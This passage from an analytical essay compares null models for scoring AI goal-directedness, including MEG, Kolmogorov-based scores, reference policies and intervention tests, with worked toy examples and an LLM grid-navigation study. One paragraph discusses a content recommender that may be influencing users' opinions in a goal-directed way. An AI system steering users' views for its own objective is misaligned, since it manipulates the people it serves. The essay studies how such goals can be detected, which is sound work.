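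Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses program length without a device mixture. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. U is a possible utility function, and M is a machine that determines the system's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. The score is the length of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the system, minus the length of a description of the goal and the beliefs.

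A mouse that always goes left should score about zero, because "always go left" is roughly as short as "being on the left is good". A long table of arbitrary moves should also score about zero. The utility function that rewards exactly those moves is as long as the table, so the two terms cancel, and for most other goals a much shorter policy would do just as well. This improves on MEG, which gives every deterministic policy the maximum score if utility functions can refer to the system's own actions. Kosoy conjectures that most randomly generated policies would score low too.

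One reader of Kosoy's proposal objected that some very capable agents might score low. A program that searches all possible plans can be short, even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to run. If such a program does as well as the system, the minimum in the formula is small. Kosoy agreed that the point was important, and regards the present formula as a toy model that should be replaced with a more realistic measure that accounts for computing time.

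A program's length also depends on its language, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. Kosoy notes that switching machines changes the score by at most a constant, whereas Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence has no useful limit on this change. But the constant can be large, and if two reasonable languages differ by 100 bits, a score of 20 bits means little while a score of 10,000 bits still means a lot. This dependence on language is still less of a problem than the effect of relabelling on the uniform policy, which grows with every decision.

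Nobody can calculate g exactly, because no program can find K in general. Kosoy also considers a variant that is easier to approximate. It replaces the shortest policy with the chance that a randomly drawn program would do at least as well:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log (1/P(at least as good)) − K(U, M) ]

If one random program in 1,024 did as well as the system and the goal took 4 bits to describe, the score would be 10 − 4 = 6 bits. Untrained neural networks could replace the random programs, since they also tend towards simple behaviour and take little compute to sample. More than 3 per cent of the simplest untrained networks solved the pole-balancing task CartPole, so a system that solved it would score at most 5 bits, before subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal. The drawback is that the score would depend on the network design.

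### Reference policies

Instead of imagining possible systems, an analyst can measure what a system does without the influence in question. That behaviour becomes the reference policy, and the score is the relative entropy

D = Σ p ln(p/r)

where p is the probability that the system takes an action and r is the probability under the reference. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. With a uniform reference it equals ln n minus the entropy of the system's policy.

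Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, uses the same quantity as the cost of controlling a system. The controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly, and the control cost measures how far they depart from the passive dynamics, the system's behaviour without control. In one example, a controller can bias a fair coin, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone has an average cost of 0.5, while forcing tails has a cost of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The best choice is to reduce the chance of heads to 27 per cent, for a total cost of 0.38, of which 0.11 is the control cost.

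In general, the best controller multiplies each passive probability by a factor that grows with the desirability of the next state, which makes it a Boltzmann policy with the passive dynamics as its base measure. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives the cost of control an adjustable weight λ, so for a single choice 1/λ has the same role as the rationality parameter β. An analyst could therefore keep MEG's method and replace the uniform policy with a reference policy on both sides of the comparison.

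The robot whose worn wheel makes it turn right 80 per cent of the time would presumably still do so with its dock-seeking program switched off, and its record in that state could replace the uniform policy as the reference. If the dock is on the right and the robot turns right 80 per cent of the time, it then scores 0 instead of 0.19 nats per junction. If the dock is on the left and the robot turns left 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.83, because it has to overcome the wheel's pull to the right.

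A reference policy also solves the problem of the relabelled mouse. When utility depends only on success or failure, the baseline success rate q is now how often the reference policy succeeds, not the share of labels that count as success. Recording walking and running separately does not change how often a reference mouse reaches the cheese, so the score stays the same.

The reference must give some probability to everything the system might do. If the reference is a switched-off robot that never moves, any movement gives an infinite divergence. Todorov forbids transitions that have zero passive probability, which makes sense when they are physically impossible, but a score must be defined for whatever the system does. Many systems also have no natural uncontrolled state to use as the reference. Todorov says the passive dynamics in discrete problems will usually be a random walk, which for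 a robot in a grid is close to the uniform policy.

A harder problem is that the reference behaviour may already reflect goals. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* compares a trained mouse with a naive one that does not know where a platform is. The naive mouse is a useful null because it has the same body and habits, but it may be looking for the platform just as eagerly. If so, the difference between the two measures what the trained mouse has learned about the platform's location, not whether it wants to get there.

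For a language model, the obvious null model is the pretrained version, before further training. Xu and Rivera speculate that pretraining tends to produce models that are not goal-directed, because it corrects the model on every piece of text instead of rewarding a distant result. If so, the pretrained version is a reasonable null. However, people with goals wrote most of the text it learned to predict. For example, a model that predicts chess games between strong players well has to favour moves that help to win.

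Suppose a pretrained model chooses the more profitable of two options 70 per cent of the time, and further training raises this to 80 per cent. The final model scores 0.03 nats per choice against the pretrained reference and 0.19 against the uniform policy. The lower score measures how much further training added. It does not show that the model barely pursues profit, since most of the tendency could have been there already.

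The total divergence from a pretrained model is even less useful as a measure of agency, because it counts every change. If further training raises the chance that a reply begins with "Certainly" from 1 to 90 per cent, that change alone adds 3.8 nats. An analyst can avoid this by choosing a utility function and counting only the part of the change that the function predicts.

### Maximum entropy under constraints

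Some ecologists keep maximum entropy as the null model but give it more information. A mechanistic model usually has free parameters, and fitting them uses some facts about the data. *Reinterpreting Maximum Entropy in Ecology* (O'Dwyer, Rominger and Xiao, 2017) therefore gives the same facts to a maximum entropy distribution, to test whether the mechanism predicts anything beyond them.

Their method applies to models of the form

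P(n) = A h(n) exp(−αF(n))

where F is the only statistic one needs to estimate α, and A makes the probabilities sum to 1. The maximum entropy distribution with the same average F has the same form without h(n). Everything the mechanism adds is therefore in h(n), its base measure. The score is the log-probability of the data under the mechanism minus the log-probability under the null.

Neutral theory, for example, assumes that no species has an advantage over any other. It predicts that the number of species with n individuals is proportional to (1 − ν)ⁿ/n, where ν is the rate at which new species appear. The average number of individuals per species is enough to fit ν, so that average is the constraint, and the mechanism contributes the factor h(n) = 1/n. If the average is 10, neutral theory predicts that 27 per cent of species have a single individual, while maximum entropy predicts 10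 per cent for the same average.

O'Dwyer and colleagues tested a version of neutral theory that includes body size against maximum entropy on 75 forest plots and 2,958 bird survey routes. When they described each species by its number of individuals and its total mass, maximum entropy beat neutral theory at every site. When they described the mass of each individual separately, using the same data and constraints, neutral theory beat maximum entropy at most sites. Neutral theory's two predictions agree once the individual masses are added up, but maximum entropy's two predictions do not. Maximum entropy predictions can therefore still depend on how the data are described, even when the constraints are the same.

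For a system that pursues a goal, the relevant statistic is expected utility, so the ecologists' procedure would make the Boltzmann policy the null model. MEG uses that policy as its goal hypothesis, so the hypothesis would add nothing to the null.

MEG tests whether a system's success is surprising, while the ecologists' procedure takes the level of success as given and tests whether a particular mechanism explains the rest of the behaviour. Suppose a robot choosing among docks with 1, 2 and 3 units of charge picks the best one 62 per cent of the time and each of the others 19 per cent. Its MEG score is 0.14 nats per choice. The Boltzmann policy with the same average charge picks the docks 14, 29 and 57 per cent of the time respectively, and a model that uses the robot's actual choice frequencies predicts its choices only 0.03 nats per choice better than that policy. This second number measures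 how the robot errs, so an analyst should not use it to judge whether the robot seeks charge at all.

A constraint that a habit can satisfy is more useful for detecting goals. We could require the null to turn left as often as the system does overall, and otherwise maximise entropy. Suppose the cheese is on the left 80 per cent of the time. A mouse that always goes left and a mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on, both have a MEG score of 0.19. The constrained null predicts the always-left mouse perfectly, so no goal can improve on that prediction. The other mouse goes left 68 per cent of the time. Its moves have an average surprise of 0.63 nats under the constrained null and 0.50 nats under a forecast that it will find the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.13 nats of evidence for cheese-seeking.

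Anyone who builds such a null also has to decide how strictly to impose the constraints. Shuffling a record preserves its totals exactly in every sample, while maximum entropy usually preserves them only on average. Caruso, Clemente and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fluctuating ecological networks* that the two methods can give different and even opposite results when each species has its own constraint, as one study of plants and their pollinators found.

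If a robot makes 20 turns, ten of them to the left, the version that fixes the number of left turns exactly makes the record 5.7 times as probable as the version that fixes only the average, a difference of 1.7 nats. If the robot instead makes two turns in each of ten rooms, one left and one right, and each room has its own constraint, the difference grows to 10 ln 2 = 6.9 nats. Caruso and colleagues prefer constraints on averages because the observed numbers would vary if the observation were repeated, and that argument applies equally to a robot's turns.

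### Nulls that absorb the effect

The more a null model takes from the data, the more likely it is to include the effect under test. Colwell and Winkler named this the Narcissus effect in 1984. Suppose competition has driven some species off a group of islands. To see what the islands would look like without competition, an ecologist shuffles the surviving species among them. But competition has shaped the list of survivors, so the shuffled islands may resemble the real ones, making competition seem unimportant.

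A null model that matches how often a mouse goes left can hide the mouse's goal. If the cheese is on each side half the time, a mouse that always finds it scores 0.69 nats per move. If the cheese is on the left 80 per cent of the time, the same mouse goes left 80 per cent of the time, the null matches that rate, and the score falls to 0.50. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse always goes left, the null predicts every move, and the score is 0. An analyst can then detect the goal only by moving the cheese.

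Other replacements can reproduce goal-directed behaviour in less obvious ways. A Solomonoff mixture includes planners among its devices, and a pretrained model may have learned goals from its training text. A device mixture with enough contexts can learn a separate response to every situation the system has met, so assuming a goal adds little to the mixture's predictions. Orseau and colleagues avoided this by letting their devices see only one cell ahead. The restriction was reasonable for that experiment, but it makes their result evidence only against short-sighted devices, not against every system without a goal.

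Habits and goals can produce the same behaviour, so no null model can separate them in every case. If the null is too simple, researchers will mistake habits for goals, and if it is too flexible, they will dismiss real goals as habits. Someone screening AI systems for dangerous goals may prefer false alarms to missed goals, but someone claiming to have found a goal should use the more flexible null to reduce the risk of mistaking a habit for one.

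### What still speaks for the uniform policy

The uniform policy rarely builds a goal into the null model, because it isn't based on the system's behaviour. The exceptions are goals best achieved by choosing at random, as in matching pennies. The uniform policy also gives every available action some probability, so the score is never infinite.

The uniform policy is also simple and public, and it needs no training data, no earlier version of the system and no period of observation with the goal switched off. An outside evaluator who can see only the finished product may have none of these. With a device mixture, by contrast, nobody else can check the result until the author publishes every context and weight.

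An analyst can combine simplicity and habits in one null model by giving half the weight to the uniform policy and half to a device mixture. For any record, the combined null's surprise is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats higher than that of the better of the two. For the 100 random moves in the grid, its surprise would be 139.3 nats, close to the uniform policy's 138.6. For the system running in circles, it would be 18.7 nats, compared with 34.7 for the uniform policy.

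## How to test an agency score before relying on it

A null model that allows for habits lowers the risk of mistaking them for goals, but a particular score may still reflect that mistake. An analyst can find out with five checks.

1. Redescribe the actions. Split or merge labels in ways that should not matter, and compute the score again. The score fails if it changes a lot, or if two systems swap places in a ranking.
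2. Swap the null model. Replace the uniform policy with a model that can learn habits. The score fails if most of the evidence for a goal disappears.
3. Score a system known to have no goal, with the same actions and surroundings. The score fails if such systems often do as well as the one under test.
4. Move the goal and keep recording. The goal hypothesis fails if the behaviour does not follow the goal.
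5. Report the outcome space, the null model and the class of utility functions along with the number. The report fails if a second analyst with the same record cannot reproduce the score.

### A walker in a corridor

Suppose a walker takes 20 steps in a long corridor with a goal at the right-hand end, and 18 of them are to the right. If utility is the number of steps towards the goal, the MEG score is 7.4 nats, which looks like evidence of almost 1,600 to 1 that the walker is pursuing the goal.

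This score fails the first check, as it did for the relabelled mouse. Recording walking and running to the right as separate actions lowers the score to 3.0 nats, and doing the same for walking and running to the left raises it to 14.1 nats.

For the second check, we can compare a goal model with a habit model. The goal model expects steps towards the goal, and the habit model expects steps to the right. Each has an unknown error rate, and we treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a model predicts k of n steps correctly, its surprise is

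ln [ (n + 1) × n! / (k! (n − k)!) ]

The flat prior gives each possible number of correct predictions, k out of n, a probability of 1/(n + 1), and divides it equally among the n!/(k!(n − k)!) orders in which they could occur. For 18 correct steps out of 20 there are 190 orders, so the surprise is ln(21 × 190) = 8.3 nats. The uniform policy's surprise is 20 ln 2 = 13.9 nats. The goal model and the habit model are therefore each favoured over the uniform policy by 263 to 1, and the odds between the two are even. Splitting the labels leaves these odds even, provided both models divide steps to the right between walking and running in the same way.

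The third check shows the same problem. A motor with a 90 per cent chance of stepping right each time has no goal, yet it takes at least 18 of 20 steps to the right in 68 per cent of trials. Steps chosen by a fair coin reach that count in 0.02 per cent of trials. An analyst who tested only the coin would conclude that systems without goals almost never score this high. Scoring a system that clearly pursues the goal, such as a simple planning program, also helps, because a measure that gives everything a low score would pass the third check.

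For the fourth check, we move the goal to the left-hand end and record 20 more steps. The table gives each model's total surprise, in nats, over all 40 steps.

| Next 20 steps | Goal model | Habit model | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 left, 2 right | 15.1 | 29.4 | 27.7 |
| 10 left, 10 right | 26.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| 2 left, 18 right | 29.4 | 15.1 | 27.7 |

If the walker turns round, the goal model has predicted 36 of 40 steps and the habit model only 20, so the odds favour the goal model by 1.5 million to 1. If the first five steps after the move are all to the left, the odds are already 1,600 to 1. If the walker keeps going right, the odds favour the habit model by the same amount. If it starts going back and forth, the odds stay even, because neither model predicts that moving the goal will make the walker less consistent.

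An analyst who uses MEG has to score both layouts together, because the unsigned score treats consistent avoidance of the goal like consistent pursuit. A walker that keeps going right takes only 2 of its last 20 steps towards the goal, but if the layouts are scored separately, it gets 7.4 nats for each, the same as a walker that turns round. With a single β for all 40 steps, the walker that turns round scores 14.7 nats and the one that keeps going right scores 0.

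The fifth check would require a statement like "The score is 14.7 nats over 40 steps, measured against a uniform policy. Left and right steps were recorded once each, the utility function counts steps towards the goal, and β was fitted to the record." Since the uniform policy is a poor null model here, the report should add that the goal model beats the habit model by 14.2 nats.

Moving the goal cannot distinguish a system that pursues the goal from one that steps by reflex towards whichever side the goal is on. A model of the reflex makes exactly the same predictions as the goal model, so its surprise is also 15.1 nats. To tell them apart, we need to change something other than the goal's position.

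### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it, the firm would probably change its price, whereas the rock would do nothing different in a wider pipe.

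We can apply this test to the walker by putting the goal back on the right and reversing the controls, so that the command "left" moves the walker right. After it has had time to practise, we record 20 more commands. A reflex still produces "right", which now takes the walker away from the goal. Suppose the walker instead gives "left" 18 times. The goal model has then predicted 54 of 60 commands, with a surprise of 21.8 nats, and the reflex model 38, with a surprise of 41.3 nats, about the same as the uniform policy's 41.6.

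Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can learn about before settling on a policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge. If a system fails to adapt to the second kind, that is not evidence that it lacks a goal.

One test case is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, a mouse that wants cheese should switch to choosing left. If the experimenter does both, it should choose right again. A mouse that switches direction whenever its surroundings change would wrongly choose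 left in this last case.

The method can also distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from either square, a mouse that wants only cheese has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake still does.

This definition excludes some systems that score highly on other measures. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will go on using it as before, so the thermostat is not an agent. A policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent either once training has stopped. But engineers who knew about the rewiring would have designed the thermostat differently, and retraining in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process, or the policy together with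 its training, as an agent.

Including the training process can change a safety assessment. Researchers proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such user models from past data. If people reacted differently to recommended content, that data would change, which would change the user model and, in turn, the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender may therefore be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

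Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent responds to every change with its best available policy. A walker that errs on one step in ten violates this assumption. MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. It also requires the analyst to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". It can find an agent in a diagram of the mouse that has these labels but not in an equivalent diagram without them.

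They also acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different MEG scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. The procedure avoids this weakness. They suggest that computing MEG on behaviour after interventions might help, and the combined score for the walker's two layouts is a simple example of this.

No series of interventions can rule out every device. A longer reflex could respond to both the position of the goal and the setting of the controls, and would pass both tests. But each new kind of change that a system handles requires a more complicated reflex, while the description "it wants to reach the goal" stays the same length. Device mixtures compare descriptions in this way, and interventions provide the data needed to favour one over the other.

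### A language model in altered grids

Arghal and colleagues (2026) varied the grids in which GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square. Averaged over different wall densities, the share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 per cent in 7 by 7 grids to 78.7 per cent in 15 by 15 grids. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which keep the task equally difficult. With 300 pairs of grids for each change, they found no significant difference in the model's success rate or its share of optimal moves.

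Swapping the start with the goal is the closest of these to moving the walker's goal. However, a test for an average difference can miss a habit of favouring one direction. Suppose a walker goes right 90 per cent of the time, and the goal is equally often at either end. Swapping the ends lowers its share of correct steps from 90 to 10 per cent in half the corridors and raises it from 10 to 90 per cent in the other half, so the average change is zero. The language model's good overall performance is better evidence against a fixed direction, because this walker would be right only half the time. The fourth check should therefore use the size of the change in each pair, or the worse of the two results.

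None of these changes altered what the commands do. A language model's weights are fixed after training, but an experimenter could reverse the controls and explain the reversal in the prompt. This would come closer to the test Kenton and colleagues propose.

Arghal and colleagues also tested for goals that nobody had given the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

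In another grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The right comparison is how often the model takes the same path without the key, because it might favour that path anyway. If the null model instead takes each path half the time, a bias towards that path would look like a preference for keys.

Researchers also need a null model when they look inside a system. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict a model's moves from its internal activity. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time using activity from just after the model had reasoned, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.25⁵, or 0.1 per cent, for random guessing.

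Random guessing is a weak baseline for the second comparison, because successive moves in a grid are not independent. Suppose the model repeats its previous move 70 per cent of the time and is equally likely to start in any direction. A decoder that ignored the internal activity and always predicted five moves up would then be right 0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 6 per cent of the time. A decoder trained only on the usual sequences of moves would be a better baseline.

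Reading information from a system also doesn't show that the system uses it. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity recorded when the model or the goal was in another position. Replacing it in one layer of the network never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, although replacing it in all layers at once could. The information that guides the model therefore seems to be spread across layers, and the study does not establish that the model acts on the decoded map.

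### Whether an optimum can replace the null

Comparing a system with the best possible behaviour does not remove the need to describe a system without goals, because the optimum fixes only the top of the scale. If the walker gets one point for each step towards the goal and none for a step away, it earns 18 of a possible 20 points, or 90 per cent of the optimum. If it loses a point for each step away, the same behaviour earns 16 points, or 80 per cent.

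Everitt and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average return of a random policy from both the system's return and the optimum. The walker's score is then (18 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.8 with the first way of awarding points and (16 − 0)/(20 − 0) = 0.8 with the second. However, the score again depends on the choice of null model. If we instead subtract the return of the motor that steps right 90 per cent of the time, the walker's score is 0.

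Some conclusions require an optimum but no null model. The score of Everitt and colleagues is below 1 whenever a system does worse than its capabilities allow, as long as the random policy earns less than the optimum. Their finding that most of the models did not fully use their capabilities therefore does not depend on the null model. The size of the shortfall does depend on it, and so does any claim that a system pursues the goal at all. A system can behave almost optimally without pursuing the goal, as the motor does while the goal is on the right.

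The optimal policy can also contain a maximum entropy assumption. When several moves are equally good, Arghal and colleagues define the optimal policy as choosing uniformly among them. One of their measures compares the model's policy with this one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure of how much two distributions differ. If two moves are optimal and a system always makes the same one, its divergence is 0.22 nats even though it never makes a mistake. Their main measure, the share of moves that are optimal, does not have this problem.

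### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on how the observer describes the system and its possible goals. In two of their examples, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, or ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. These examples support the argument only weakly, because MEG's score of zero is correct when behaviour cannot reveal a goal.

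The corridor had a similar problem before we moved the goal, because we could not tell from the record whether the system had a goal or a habit. We can fix this with a better experiment, such as putting cheese in the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that whether the mouse can affect its utility in the black hole case depends on how we model the situation, since we could treat entering from the left and entering from the right as different outcomes. If we do, and allow any utility function over those outcomes, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 instead of zero. But that is its score for wanting to enter from the left, and its score for wanting to be in the black hole is zero under both descriptions. The case is therefore a reason to report which class of utility functions was used, but it doesn't show that the score for a stated goal is arbitrary.

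A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap one cheese for another, but some finer distinction will always remain untested. Defenders of agency measures therefore have to accept that a high score supports all the goals that predict the same behaviour in the situations tested, not one in particular.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect a system's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. That conclusion is too strong. If the tasks require different answers to some inputs, running a network on those inputs will show which task it learned, so its weights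 must contain that information. The experiment shows only that these classifiers could not find it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about relativity but still think that agency can be studied scientifically. They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which has to specify four things:

- where the boundary between the system and its surroundings lies;
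- which causal variables decide whether the system is the source of its actions;
- what distinguishes a meaningful goal from a trivial one, since even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing just that;
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The boundary matters because the thermostat fails the test of Kenton and colleagues by itself but passes it together with its designers. They also accept that their results depend on which variables the analyst chooses. If the analyst leaves out what a system really values, their procedure will identify a means to it as the goal.

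A defender of observer-relative measures can accept all of this and give up the idea that a system has one true agency score. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed of a train. Similarly, once we specify the two models of the walker, the 14.2 nats between them don't depend on the observer's opinion.

The defender should hold that some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it. Moving the goal tests predictive power. Someone who says the walker has a habit of going right expects about 18 of its next 20 steps to be to the right, and will be wrong if it turns round.

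Rajcic and Søgaard do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and are open to using them as practical tools if researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings. They prefer to watch how AI systems behave in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without trying to define goals. But observers would still need a null model to decide how much persistence is remarkable, because a walker that merely tends to keep its heading can end up three times as far from its start as an ordinary random walker.
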